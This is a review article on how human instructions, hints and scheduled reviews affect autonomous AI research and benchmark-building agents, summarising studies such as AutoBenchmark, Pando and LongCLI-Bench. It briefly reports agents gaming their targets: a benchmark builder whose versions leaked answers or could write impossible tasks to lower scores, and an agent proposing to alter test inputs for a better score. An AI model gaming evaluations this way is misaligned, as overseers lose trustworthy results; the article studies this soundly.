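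An article published by O'Reilly describes an overnight run that stalled for a more mundane reason. Experiments 30 to 38 produced nothing worth keeping, so the author read the logs. A linter, a program that tidies code, had been changing a learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 every time the agent saved its file. The agent checked the recorded code changes but not the file that ran, and the author lost about four hours of computing. The author helped by suspecting a problem, not by suggesting a new idea, and plans to add a three-line automatic check of the file before each experiment.

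In *Human-in-the-loop as local-minima escape*, Konrad looks for similar rescues in the log of schmidhuber-problems, a software project based on papers by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. Konrad typed 40 prompts and says eight of them changed the project's direction, though one of those set the original goal. No score had stalled in this project. In the main example, the agents were creating a separate branch in the shared code repository for every small program and were on course for 72. Konrad objected, and the lead agent changed the procedure within seven minutes and kept to the new one. In the other example, worker agents went idle without reporting their results, and the lead agent noticed and corrected this itself. The log shows that a person can spot a bad working habit, but it offers little evidence about plateaus in research.

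### Could a scheduled review replace the person?

Prolific suggests that the scaffold could prompt the agent to step back every so many experiments, or whenever progress stalls. Qu and Lu (2026), in *Bilevel Autoresearch*, tested something close to this on Karpathy's original task, in which an agent improves the training of a small language model. The score, in bits per byte, measures how badly the model predicts text, so a larger reduction is better. Each run had 30 five-minute experiments, and the same DeepSeek model served as both agent and reviewer.

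| Set-up | Change in score, three runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | −0.009, −0.008, −0.011 | −0.009 |
| Strategy review every five experiments | 0.000, −0.010, −0.009 | −0.006 |
| Strategy review, plus rewriting the search program | −0.065, −0.011, −0.058 | −0.045 |
| Rewriting the search program only | −0.001, −0.063, −0.039 | −0.034 |

In the plain loop, the agent found two small improvements, then kept proposing them and was rejected up to 22 times in a row. The reviewer recognised this, froze the settings that no longer helped and directed the agent to others. The agent tried more things but did no better.

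The review also ruled out reducing the batch size, the change that produced the largest gains. A smaller batch uses less data per update, so more updates fit into five minutes. The agent had tried a larger batch, which failed, and the reviewer then told it not to change the batch size in either direction. A person might have asked about smaller batches, but a different agent may not need the hint. The agent in the O'Reilly article halved the batch size unprompted in its fourth experiment, and this was its biggest gain.

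Letting the model rewrite the search program, again without human help, appears to have worked much better. One rewrite, for example, stopped the agent from returning to settings it had recently tried. However, in the three runs with rewriting only, the new code was never successfully applied, and two of them still found the smaller batch. Some of the apparent benefit could therefore be luck, and three runs per set-up are too few to tell.

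Qu and Lu's reviewer could only choose among existing settings, so it couldn't have proposed LoRA or a new way to filter the data. This means their study isn't quite a test of Prolific's question. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a similarly restricted loop that received one overall score and could only rebalance its existing data or adjust the training settings. It stalled at 55.0 after seven rounds.

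A broader review did seem to help in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026). Six agents worked on research questions from published papers without seeing the answers. Every 50 turns, they had to assess their work from the viewpoint of a human researcher, and a supervisor agent held them to the research plans they had proposed. On one task, the agents recovered 75.8 per cent of the paper's findings with both the reviews and the supervisor, and 57.9 per cent with neither, averaged over three runs each. One review led an agent to stop analysing the fixed walls in a puzzle game and study the movable boxes, which were more relevant to the research question.

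But the supervisor's job was to stop agents from changing direction too soon, whereas Prolific's agent needed prompting to change direction. Of the supervisor's reviews, 71.7 per cent led to further work on the existing idea. Du and Chung also removed the two mechanisms together, so it is unknown how much the reviews alone contributed. Even with both in place, an author of the original paper rated three quarters of the agents' other proposals 1 or 2 out of 5.

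Better instructions at the start may make some reviews unnecessary. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent had instructions to behave like a careful experimentalist. No human steered the research. The agent kept revising its idea of the problem, and its best score improved from 1.010 to 0.958 bits per byte. This loop also slowed down, with the final phase contributing less than 0.001 of that improvement.

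A scheduled review also depends on the model's judgment at a point in the run when that judgment may be weakest. Ji and Ding found that as successful changes accumulated, a model's accuracy at choosing the better of two proposed changes fell from 82.8 to 56.9 per cent, although it remained just as willing to choose. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) argues that agents can mistake activity and analysis for progress, and proposes having an evaluator outside the loop judge them on real results. Such an evaluator would help a scaffold detect a plateau, but someone or something would still have to suggest what to try next.

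## One benchmark-building run continued with and without human instructions

In 2026, researchers at FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, copied a stalled run in which an agent was building a benchmark, a set of test tasks for other AI agents. They continued the run twice, once with three instructions from a person and once without. The agent built a much harder benchmark when it had the instructions. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, also varied how much a person told the agent before it started.

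A benchmark is harder to check than a compiler. Low scores can mean that the benchmark is difficult, as a good one should be, but agents also score low if a task is impossible, the marking is wrong or the sources are made up. An agent building a benchmark only to produce low scores could write impossible tasks.

### How the agent builds a test

The set-up is called AutoBenchmark. Its agent runs on Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) announced in July. A run has ten iterations, and each produces a benchmark of ten tasks:

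1. A fresh session of the agent decides what ability to measure, compares at least three designs, gathers sources and writes the tasks. It also writes the marking criteria and a reference solution for each task.
2. The scaffold runs the reference solutions through the real grader. They must score at least 0.9 out of 1, which shows that the tasks are solvable. If they don't, another session repairs the benchmark.
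3. Two models, the solvers, attempt every task once, with up to 24 hours for each. One is Muse Spark 1.1 itself, and the other is Muse Glimmer, a considerably weaker model.
4. Five judges review the benchmark, each on one criterion: whether it measures what it claims to measure, whether it is correct, whether a stronger agent could solve it with the material provided, whether it is useful, and whether it is sound overall.
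5. The next session starts from the best version so far, which is the one with the lowest Muse Spark score among those that passed all five judges. The agent can read the solvers' answers, their marks and the verdicts.

Like the loops in the previous section, this one searches for a better score, but the judges can reject a version that scores well. In one version, notes in the solvers' files gave away the answers. Another used two training bugs so familiar that the solvers had probably memorised them. Yet another cited a chapter of a causal inference textbook, but the saved file was a public health school's home page. In one run, the fifth version had the lowest score so far, 47.4, but failed on feasibility. The agent went back to the third version and reached 43.5 in the eighth.

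The agent might also write tasks that exploit quirks of its two solvers. To prevent this, a separate judge checks whether an independent author would make each revision without having seen any solver's answers. Li and colleagues also tested two outside models and hid the results from the agent. They ran NVIDIA's Nemotron on every version of the test and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on only the final one.

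### One sentence or a detailed specification

The study has four levels of human input:

- With no input, the agent has only general rules and picks its own subject.
- With coarse input, a person states in one sentence what the benchmark should target.
- With detailed input, a person writes a full specification and chooses the sources. This settles what to measure and much of how to measure it.
- At the last level, a person also looks at the results of an iteration and writes what the agent should do next.

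Only the last level includes an intervention. The other three differ in what the agent knows at the start, and the researchers compared them on two benchmarks. Rebuttal Bench tests whether an AI can tell whether a paper's authors have really answered a reviewer's criticism. Graveyard Bench tests whether an AI avoids proposing research ideas that earlier studies have already refuted.

These are the Rebuttal Bench scores, out of 100, for the best version from each run. Lower scores mean a harder test.

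| Human input before the run | Muse Spark 1.1 | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (agent's own choice of subject) | 90 | 84 | 80 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 |
| Detailed specification and sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 |

The sentence made little difference to these scores, but the detailed input lowered them by roughly 30 to 40 points. On Graveyard Bench, the sentence lowered scores by up to 13.8 points compared with no input. Nemotron scored 75.4 there with the sentence and 52 with the detailed input.

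The run given the sentence and the run given the detailed input both built a test of the same ability, so comparing them is fairer than comparing either with the run given no input. That run chose its own subject, which may have been easier for the solvers. It was also the only run without input, and it served as the baseline for both benchmarks.

The results for Claude Opus 5 make the single sentence look more useful:

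| Human input before the run | Rebuttal Bench | Graveyard Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (same run for both) | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 83.1 | 90.7 |
| Detailed specification and sources | 65.9 | 84.4 |

On Rebuttal Bench, the strongest solver's score was 32.1 points lower with detailed input than with no input, and 14.9 points of that drop came with the one-sentence statement of intent. On Graveyard Bench, 7.3 of the 13.6 points came with the sentence. About half the increase in difficulty for this solver therefore came with the sentence alone, although the baseline run had a different subject, which could explain some of the increase. Detailed input still produced the hardest test for every solver.

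Li and colleagues conclude that humans play a pivotal role "particularly in the ideation phase". If ideation means choosing what to measure, the Rebuttal Bench scores of the first three models don't support this very well, because the sentence already contained that choice and most of the improvement came when the person also explained how to build the test and supplied material for it.

### Advice or better sources?

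The detailed input included both a specification and sources, so we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed. For Rebuttal Bench, the person's sources included public exchanges between reviewers and authors, and a dataset in which annotators had labelled how authors responded to each criticism. When given only one sentence, the agent had to find its own material on the web. A run with the sources but without the specification would have separated the two effects.

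Another study suggests that agents can achieve a lot without advice during the run if they have good sources and a well-designed procedure. In *AutoSciBench*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had agents build tests for scientific work. In each field, the agents started from 100 questions in a benchmark made by people and from research papers that showed how scientists do such analyses. The agents then revised each task over up to ten rounds, using the solvers' attempts as feedback.

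Ten models averaged 79.8 per cent on the human-made benchmark in computational biology and 57.4 per cent on the one Claude Opus 4.8 built. In materials science, the averages were 95.7 and 70.2 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, also built benchmarks that were harder than the human-made ones, but in computational biology the difference was only 5.7 points.

These agents also had human guidance. Kim and colleagues designed a procedure in which the agent plans which ability to test, then plans the data and the question, and then writes the task. When they removed the planning steps, the tasks stayed easier through later rounds. Their agents also kept notes on what had made earlier tasks too easy. In materials science, solvers succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time on tasks that an agent wrote without these notes and 35.0 per cent of the time on tasks it wrote with them. Some of the benefit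 of a detailed specification may therefore come from general lessons about test design, which people could write once and reuse.

### Three instructions to a stalled run

The third benchmark, SilentTrain Bench, asks solvers to repair bugs that make a training run worse without causing an error message. In one task, the program finishes a pass through its data without processing any of it. The agent building the benchmark had a detailed specification and a large collection of sources, including the code histories of widely used training software. After five iterations, Muse Spark still scored above 92, so the benchmark was too easy to reveal much about strong agents.

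The researchers forked the run at iteration 6. In the guided copy, the agent received three instructions, which Li and colleagues summarise rather than print in full:

- give solvers a job that takes several hours;
- build the environment from whole source files, not from "excerpted stand-ins";
- mark repairs with "behavioral tests against the original buggy behavior", not with a deterministic checker.

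The second instruction probably makes the bug harder to find, because a solver can read a short excerpt from top to bottom but in a complete code base first has to work out where to look. The third changes what counts as a repair. A behavioural test runs the repaired program and checks that the faulty behaviour is gone, so a plausible explanation alone isn't enough to pass. None of the instructions changed the ability that the benchmark was meant to measure.

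The best versions from the two copies had these scores:

| Solver | With instructions | Without instructions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 64.2 | 88.1 | 23.9 |
| Muse Glimmer | 54.2 | 85.6 | 31.4 |
| Nemotron | 48.8 | 83.8 | 35.0 |

The difference was largest for Nemotron, whose results the agent never saw. The agent therefore probably found more than weaknesses specific to the two solvers in its loop.

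The agent in the copy without human instructions made a little progress. It still received verdicts from five judges, but their job was to find faults, not to propose a different design as the person did. They only have to list fixes for a benchmark that fails, and one that is valid but easy can pass.

The way the advice reached the agent may also have helped. In AutoBenchmark, the scaffold pauses between iterations and prepares a packet for the person with the scores, the points solvers missed and links to their full transcripts. The person's reply becomes a file that the next session can read. If the agent then builds a harder version that passes the judges, every later session starts from that version or a better one. Because the benchmark now incorporates the advice, the advice can still have an effect even if the agent never reads the file again.

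The finished tasks show that the agent followed at least two of the instructions. Solvers receive a complete code base, and a hidden behavioural test checks their repair. They must also run a command that exercises the repaired code and submit the log. Li and colleagues attribute this requirement to the person's advice, but meeting it isn't the same as running a job that takes hours, and they don't report how long the solvers worked.

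As in Lim and colleagues' study, the instructions that worked told the agent what to do instead of only asking it to reconsider.

### How much the fork can show

Both copies had the same agent, goal, sources and first five iterations, so earlier differences can't explain the result. The three solvers all took the same two benchmarks, and their agreement is good evidence that the guided benchmark was harder. But with only one guided copy and one unguided copy, we can't estimate how often such instructions would help.

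Each score is an average over ten tasks with one attempt at each. If scores on individual tasks had a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 11 points. The differences in the fork are two to three times that size, while the sentence's 5.6-point effect on Muse Spark in Rebuttal Bench is only about half of it. This calculation leaves out chance variation in what the agent built after the fork. To measure that, the researchers would have to repeat the fork. By the rule of thumb given earlier, four copies with instructions and four without would be enough if the instructions shifted the score by twice the standard deviation between runs.

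The third instruction changed how repairs were graded, and stricter grading would lower the scores even if the bugs were no harder to repair. Behavioural tests are probably a better way to grade repairs, so the change may have improved the benchmark, but it means the difference of 24 to 35 points doesn't measure task difficulty alone. Applying behavioural tests to the repairs from the unguided copy would show how much of the difference came from the grading.

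The judges' approval is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because Muse Spark 1.1 wrote the tasks, attempted them, marked the answers and acted as all five judges. In one sample task from Rebuttal Bench, about a study of a brain region in mice, the paper's reviewer had written that the authors' answers were satisfactory, but the agent's answer key lists two of the reviewer's criticisms as partly resolved and one as not resolved. The key could be right, since reviewers sometimes don't press every point, and solvers aren't supposed to treat the reviewer's satisfaction as proof. But a solver that agreed with the reviewer on all three points would lose more than a third of the marks for what may be a reasonable difference of opinion.

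The Graveyard Bench sample has a different problem: it doesn't match the test Li and colleagues describe. In their description, solvers see a neutral research goal and propose ten ideas without being told which idea has failed. In the sample task, solvers learn the idea at the start, which is to give farming households lockable pesticide boxes to prevent self-poisoning. They also receive the trial that found no significant effect and must decide whether it refutes the idea. This tests how well an AI reads a trial, not whether it avoids failed ideas when proposing its own. A human expert checking the final benchmarks would probably have noticed the mismatch.

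### Could another model have given the instructions?

The result supports giving specific advice, but it doesn't show that the advice had to come from a person. The study didn't include a copy of the run in which another model read the same packet and wrote three equally specific instructions.

Some evidence suggests that models can give this kind of advice. AutoBenchmark builds on *Autodata*, an earlier Meta project by Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026). In that project, one model writes training questions, a weak and a strong solver try to answer them, and then another model judges the questions. For questions about legal documents, the judge gives the writer concrete suggestions, such as "push the question toward step-wise application of the holding rather than recall". The first questions were too hard for the weak solver to learn much from. After an average of about five rounds,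 the weak solver's score had risen from 0.159 to 0.283 out of 1, while the strong solver's had barely changed.

Questions about computer science papers had the opposite problem. When the writer received feedback, the weak solver's average fell from 0.677 to 0.458 and the strong solver's rose from 0.696 to 0.772. Part of this change results from the acceptance rule, because the loop accepted only questions on which the weak solver scored below 0.5 and the strong solver scored at least 0.65. The loop found an acceptable question for fewer than three in ten papers.

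Kulikov and colleagues therefore show that a model's suggestions can help adjust the difficulty of single questions. Redesigning a whole benchmark is a bigger job, and for SilentTrain someone had to notice that the tasks were easy because the agent had replaced real programs with excerpts. A model might have noticed this if asked directly. In Prolific's case, the same model that had stalled in the loop proposed a better recipe when asked.

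The authors weren't neutral about the answer. Jason Weston, one of the study's senior authors, had already argued for joint research by people and AI in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), written with Foerster. In the paper that describes AutoBenchmark, Li and colleagues also use simulated users to train agents to work with people. But they expect the need for human input to change as models improve, and they propose using AutoBenchmark to track how it changes.

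Their agent was already out of date when they published the results in late October, because Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 at the start of September (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026). A newer model may need less help, but a model that is better at solving tasks isn't necessarily better at designing them. In the study by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol was generally the stronger solver, yet Claude Opus 4.8 built the harder tests.

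## Benchmarks that give human hints to struggling agents

The three instructions that helped the benchmark-building agent all came from a single run. Other researchers have given agents hints across sets of tasks, and the agents' results often improved a lot. But the people who wrote these hints had usually built the tasks or seen a solution, an advantage that the supervisor of a real project rarely has.

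### An AI intern with a mentor

*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes Trainee-Bench, a simulated workplace where the agent plays an intern. The agent receives two to six tasks with deadlines, such as auditing transactions, attending a meeting or planning an advertising campaign. The instructions leave out essential information, which the agent has to find in files or get from simulated colleagues. For example, if it asks the marketing manager how to plan the campaign, she tells it where to find a handbook. Each task has checkpoints, and the score is the share the agent reaches.

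The researchers had a person give hints to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a subset of the hard tasks, and the model's average score rose from 0.24 to 0.83. They compare this with a separate experiment in which the agent learned from its own experience. It worked through some tasks, received feedback on the checkpoints it had missed, wrote down lessons, and then did similar tasks on a second simulated day. Its score rose by only 0.04 on hard tasks and fell by 0.11 on easy ones. The lessons often concerned a checkpoint that was no longer the problem.

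The person gave the hints in tiers. Fu and colleagues describe them for two tasks:

| Task | What the person told the agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising campaign | Nothing | 0.31 |
| | Use the correct population density figures, not ones read off the map images | 0.62 |
| | Treat the choice of advertising channels as a knapsack problem | 0.85 |
| | Both of these | 1.00 |
| Team event | Nothing | 0.17 |
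| | The valid dates, with all the necessary data files | 0.72 |
| | Which data fields to use, and how to get distances from the map | 0.72 |
| | The full strategy, including trying every possible date | 0.72 |

In a knapsack problem, each item has a cost and a value, and the goal is to choose the items that give the most total value within a budget. Someone with experience in optimisation could recognise that the campaign is a knapsack problem without solving it. This hint contained no results, but it raised the score more than the correct data did.

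The agent was supposed to work out the density figures and the valid dates itself. In the event task, the whole gain came from the hint that supplied the dates and files. The later hints about method added nothing, because the agent still made mistakes in the calculations.

GPT-4o was already old when Fu and colleagues published these results in January 2026. In their main test it scored 0.19 on hard tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash, a newer Google model, scored 0.56 with no hints. So the person probably did some work that a better model can do alone.

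### Plans and guidance for programming agents

*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger agents on 20 command-line programming tasks. The agents had to build programs from scratch, add features, fix bugs or restructure code. On average, a task involves more than 15,000 lines of code and would take an expert over 1,000 minutes. An attempt passes only if the program meets every tested requirement and everything that worked before still works.

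Without human hints, the best agents passed about one attempt in six, and roughly 40 per cent of their attempts got less than 30 per cent of the way. The researchers read 50 failed attempts and found that agents often made a superficial fix, ran the same command, got the same error and repeated this until they ran out of steps. Agents also blamed the code for faults in the computer's set-up, and forgot earlier constraints. A supervisor could notice the repeated command without knowing how to solve the task.

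Feng and colleagues compared several kinds of help:

- In self-correction, the agent sees the test results and tries again, for three rounds in total.
- With a plan, a person gives the agent the key steps before it starts, but no code.
- With interactive guidance, the agent can ask for help up to three times. The person explains what to do next and what comes after that, and refuses any request for code.

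| Help | Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex: passed | Minutes | Claude Code with Opus 4.6: passed | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 8.8 | 16.7% | 17.6 |
| Self-correction | 40.0% | 26.7 | 55.0% | 43.8 |
| Plan | 41.7% | 10.7 | 58.3% | 15.4 |
| Interactive guidance | 45.0% | 25.9 | 58.3% | 39.6 |
| Plan and guidance | 50.0% | 22.4 | 61.7% | 35.4 |

Self-correction raised Claude Code's pass rate by 38.3 percentage points, and the best human help raised it by only 6.7 points more. If each figure covers 60 attempts, three per task, the plan beat self-correction by one attempt for Codex and two for Claude Code. These figures don't support the paper's abstract, which describes the gains from self-correction as "marginal" and those from human help as significantly higher.

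Self-correction also depended on people, who had written the tests. An agent on a real project may have no such tests, and a plan could then matter much more. As with the C compiler, good tests seem to replace much of the advice an agent would otherwise need.

The plan's clearest advantage was speed. Claude Code needed about 15 minutes with a plan and 44 with self-correction, but these times exclude the time a person spent writing the plan. The researchers spent 40 hours on average creating each task, including writing a complete solution, and the plans probably benefited from that work.

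Interactive guidance also requires the agent to recognise that it needs help, and the answer it gets may not be enough. *Origami as a Real-Image Benchmark for Procedural State-Transition Reasoning* (2026) tested agents on paper folding and found that feedback from a human instructor improved their results overall. But on the steps where agents asked a clarifying question, they succeeded 26.5 per cent of the time without the instructor and 21.9 per cent with one. These steps were harder, and the instructor's answers didn't make up for the added difficulty.

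### Does the helper know the answer?

Someone who checks in on a real project knows its goal and can read what the agent has done, but usually doesn't know which approach will succeed, as the writer of a benchmark task does. Hints from the task writer therefore show whether an agent can use the right information, but not whether a supervisor could have provided it.

Some benchmarks deliberately give agents the answer. In *InquiTree* (2026), agents retrace the research in published papers. After each wrong proposal they receive a more revealing hint, and the fourth names the correct next step so that no agent stays stuck. *InnovatorBench* (2025) gave agents full solutions to AI research tasks, which noticeably improved their work on two kinds of task. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a simulated user with a human-written plan for each task raised an agent's completion rate from 30.3 to 51.9 per cent.

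Agents can't always use a solution they are given. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) asked them to reproduce known ways of training a small language model faster. Without hints, no agent achieved more than 20 per cent of the human speed-up on average. With pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English), the best agent reached about 40 per cent, and adding written explanations raised this to about 46. Agents using the model R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, possibly because they wrote faulty code when attempting the complicated changes.

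Simulated helpers cause a related problem. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) found that a model playing the user sent messages containing code 3.46 times as often as real users did. In one session, the real user complained that the display wasn't updating, while the simulated user found the programming mistake and proposed a fix. An experiment with such a helper would overstate what an ordinary user contributes.

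### Hints for current models

Two studies from November 2026 gave hints to much newer models. In *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026), agents measure how a material conducts and stores heat. The agent designs up to four heating experiments, fits a simulator to the data, and reports a range for each property that it is 95 per cent sure contains the true value. In some tasks the simulator leaves out part of the physics, such as a glued joint inside the sample, and the fit can look excellent even when the answer is wrong.

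On these tasks, the ranges from Claude Opus 5.5 at its default setting contained the true value 62 per cent of the time. The researchers then added one of three short hints to its instructions:

- General advice on scientific practice raised this to 67 per cent.
- A warning that the ranges assume a correct simulator, with the advice to widen them, left it at 63 per cent.
- A description of a successful strategy raised it to 66 per cent. The strategy was to find conditions where the simulator is accurate, check that it fits, and use only those data.

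The researchers took the strategy from how another model, GPT-6 Astra, handled the same tasks, so they repeated the test on new ones. Opus followed the advice. The share of attempts with a gentle-heating experiment rose from 6 to 93 per cent, and the typical error fell from 13 to 6 per cent. But Opus reported narrower ranges, which missed the true value about as often as before.

The strategy worked very well for materials whose conductivity changes with temperature, because gentle heating almost removes that effect. It barely helped with glued joints, where the agent has to compare temperatures at different depths. The agent usually followed the advice, but the advice didn't contain enough information to solve every problem.

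Setting Opus's reasoning effort to the second-highest level worked better than any of the hints. With no hint, its ranges then contained the true value 97 per cent of the time, at eleven times the cost per task. A supervisor with a struggling agent might do well to try this before writing advice.

Local knowledge made a much bigger difference in the other study, *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026), in which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol managed two human workers in Cairo by chat. The model had 7,000 Egyptian pounds to build as many desk lamps as possible, and finished two in five shifts. Ahmed and Khalil then simulated the first two shifts, with another copy of the model playing the workers, the shops and the city.

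In the simulation, Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamp per attempt without a one-page note from a "previous project manager" and 9.2 with it. Claude Opus 5.5's average rose from 2.2 to 4.6. The note lists where to buy parts, who can wire them and what went wrong for earlier managers. It follows a plan that Ahmed and Khalil knew could produce nine lamps. They revised the note in response to Sol's mistakes, which may explain why Sol gained more. Sol had only five attempts with the note and five without.

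A real predecessor could know all of this, but a supervisor who had never dealt with the shops could not. That supervisor might still have caught one of Sol's worst mistakes in Cairo, which was buying only one lamp stand from a shop that had five suitable ones. Anyone who knew the goal could have questioned that purchase, but Ahmed and Khalil didn't test that kind of hint.

The table below arranges the main hints by how much their writers needed to know, starting with those closest to the answer.

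| Hint | What the writer needed to know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Valid dates and data files (Fu and colleagues) | Part of the answer | Score from 0.17 to 0.72 |
| Pseudocode (*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*) | The solution | From under 20% to about 40% of the human speed-up |
| Programming plan (Feng and colleagues) | Probably a worked solution | Claude Code's pass rate from 16.7% to 58.3% |
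| Manager's note (Ahmed and Khalil) | Local facts and a plan that works | Sol's lamps from 1.0 to 9.2 |
| Measurement strategy (Weston and colleagues) | What worked for another agent | Opus's correct ranges from 62% to 66%, with smaller errors |
| Knapsack problem (Fu and colleagues) | The type of problem | Score from 0.31 to 0.85 |
| General scientific practice (Weston and colleagues) | Nothing about the specific task | Opus's correct ranges from 62% to 67% |

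The tasks and models differ too much to compare the gains directly, but most of the large gains came from hints whose writers had a solution or knew important local facts. The knapsack hint is the best evidence here that a knowledgeable person could help a lot without either, but it comes from one task and an old model.

None of these hints was a specific tip from someone who had read the agent's work but didn't know the solution. Researchers could test such tips by giving outsiders fifteen minutes with the log of a failing attempt and comparing their hints with the task author's.

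### When guidance makes agents worse

In *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's pass rate rose as the plans it was given grew to six steps, then fell with longer plans. One model wrote plans of one to ten steps for 32 command-line tasks, mostly of moderate difficulty, and an agent running on GLM-5 tried each task once with each plan. With 32 attempts per plan length, a pass rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 9 points, so the best length could easily be a step or two away from six.

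Their explanation is that a very short plan leaves steps too large for the agent to complete reliably, while a very long one forces it to stop at milestones that don't suit the way it works. In one task, about scheduling requests to a language model, an agent given a ten-step plan kept revising intermediate decisions and never finished, but it completed the task when given only the first three steps. This is a single example, but it suggests that a supervisor can sometimes help most by getting the agent started and then not intervening.

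Wang and colleagues express this as a rule that a step should be added only if it reduces the risk in the rest of the task by more than it adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent completes a prescribed step 95 per cent of the time. If the step raises its chance of finishing the rest from 60 to 70 per cent, its overall chance rises from 60 to 66.5 per cent (0.95 × 0.70), so the step is worthwhile. If the step raises that chance only from 80 to 82 per cent, the overall chance falls from 80 to 77.9 per cent. A stronger agent should therefore need a shorter plan. Wang and colleagues confirmed this only in a simulation that added random numbers to reach a target, not with language models.

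These results are consistent with the gains in LongCLI-Bench. People wrote those plans, probably with a solution available, whereas the model that planned for GLM-5 had seen only the task description. A supervisor who doesn't know the solution is in a position similar to that model's, and has more reason to keep the plan short.

Extra structure can also help an agent without dictating its steps. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) added a layer to the scaffold that tracks the state of the task, and an agent's success rate on command-line tasks rose from 69.7 to 77.2 per cent.

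Wang and colleagues also tested rules that required more than the evidence allowed. A model had to analyse charts from incomplete data, without seeing the images. The share of answers with unsupported claims rose from 0.20 to nearly 0.90 as the researchers added up to ten general requirements for a chart analysis. When the rules instead required the model to respect the limits of the data, the share stayed near 0.35 regardless of the number of rules. Each share was calculated from about 18 answers, which another model judged.

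They describe the effect of guidance with a formula. If *p* is the chance that the agent keeps the task solvable at some stage without guidance, and *q* the chance with it, then

ln (*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)) = ln (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) + Γ.

Γ is positive if the guidance favours actions that keep the task solvable, and negative if it favours actions that don't. For *p* = 0.5, a Γ of 1 raises the chance to 73 per cent and a Γ of −1 lowers it to 27 per cent. In this model, insisting more strongly on the same advice increases the size of Γ without changing its sign, so pushing bad advice harder does more damage.

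Even accurate advice can narrow an agent's search too much. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), agents with records of earlier attempts made a useful first move sooner on all five research tasks, but finished behind agents without the records on two. On one task, the agent with the records tried every alternative design listed in them, and none beat the simple design that the other agent spent eight hours tuning. On the second, the agent without the records found a data compression method that was not in them.

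Incomplete instructions can cause more direct errors. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) tested written guides with a GPT-5.5 agent that used websites. On twenty tasks that the agent completed only with a guide, the median number of actions fell from 14 to 7. But when it had to find the café nearest a library, an incomplete guide led it to choose a café that the evidence didn't support.

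Agents may also follow wrong advice. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), 42 versions of language models had to find a target on small maps. They reached it in 78.84 per cent of attempts with helpful directions and 3.77 per cent with misleading ones. Following a route is much simpler than changing course in a research project, so agents may resist bad advice more in long runs. If they don't, a supervisor who is confident and wrong could harm a project more than one who never checks in.

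## Two long research runs in which every human input was recorded

Two research teams have published lists of what they told an agent during long projects whose outcome they didn't know, whereas the people who wrote hints for benchmark tasks usually knew the answer. One run lasted 25.5 hours and had 22 human inputs. The other lasted ten weeks, and the researchers list nine interventions. Both lists consist mostly of repairs, permissions and rules, with a few suggestions about the research.

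### Pando: 22 inputs in 25.5 hours

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools for looking inside a language model help predict what it will do. They trained 720 small models, each to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. One model, for example, approves a car only if it gets 32 miles per gallon or less. A prediction program receives ten of a model's decisions and readings from one of the tools. It guesses the rule, then uses that guess to predict the model's other 90 decisions.

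The researchers then had an agent, Claude Code, improve the prediction program. It tried 78 versions at a cost of about $600, and accuracy on the development models rose from 78.0 to 83.4 per cent. In the final evaluation on car purchases, its best version scored 82.7 per cent, compared with 80.7 for RelP, the best existing tool, which estimates how much each part of the input influenced a decision. Each figure had a margin of error of more than 3 points. In a recap on LessWrong, also titled *Pando*, one of the researchers wrote that the agent's loop "did not find better techniques". There was therefore little improvement to attribute to either the agent or the people.

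| Kind of input | Number | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | 6 | Started the session, logged in, configured tools |
| Restarts | 4 | Started the loop, or restarted it when the agent ran out of context |
| Record-keeping | 3 | Reminded the agent to write down its results |
| Permission | 1 | Let it edit library files as well as its own |
| Bug fix | 1 | Confirmed a repair the agent had already made |
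| Direction | 3 | Encouraged bolder ideas twice and a named method once |
| Constraint | 1 | Ruled out new or altered test inputs |
| Code | 3 | Rewrote the evaluation program; confirmed a bug fix |

The first five rows cover the 15 inputs that Zhong and colleagues class as setup and process management. Some of these had large effects. Permission to edit library files let the agent add RelP five minutes into the run and later rewrite the instructions for guessing a rule. A researcher noticed that the processors were mostly idle and wrote a new evaluation program that ran five times faster. The agent used it from experiment 22 onward.

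The constraint mattered because the agent had proposed changing the inputs to see how the model's decisions changed. That is a sensible way to find a rule, but every other method in the study had to work with the same ten decisions, so a higher score obtained this way would have been useless for comparison.

### What the three nudges led to

After 3 hours and 44 minutes, the agent had made 21 small changes without progress, and the researchers told it to "try more radical approaches". It responded with a procedure that builds simple candidate rules and checks them against the ten known decisions, which was the first version to beat RelP on the main development test. Zhong and colleagues call their message the most consequential of their interventions, though they credit the agent with the idea for the procedure. Like Prolific's five-minute question, the message worked even though it contained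 no idea about the method.

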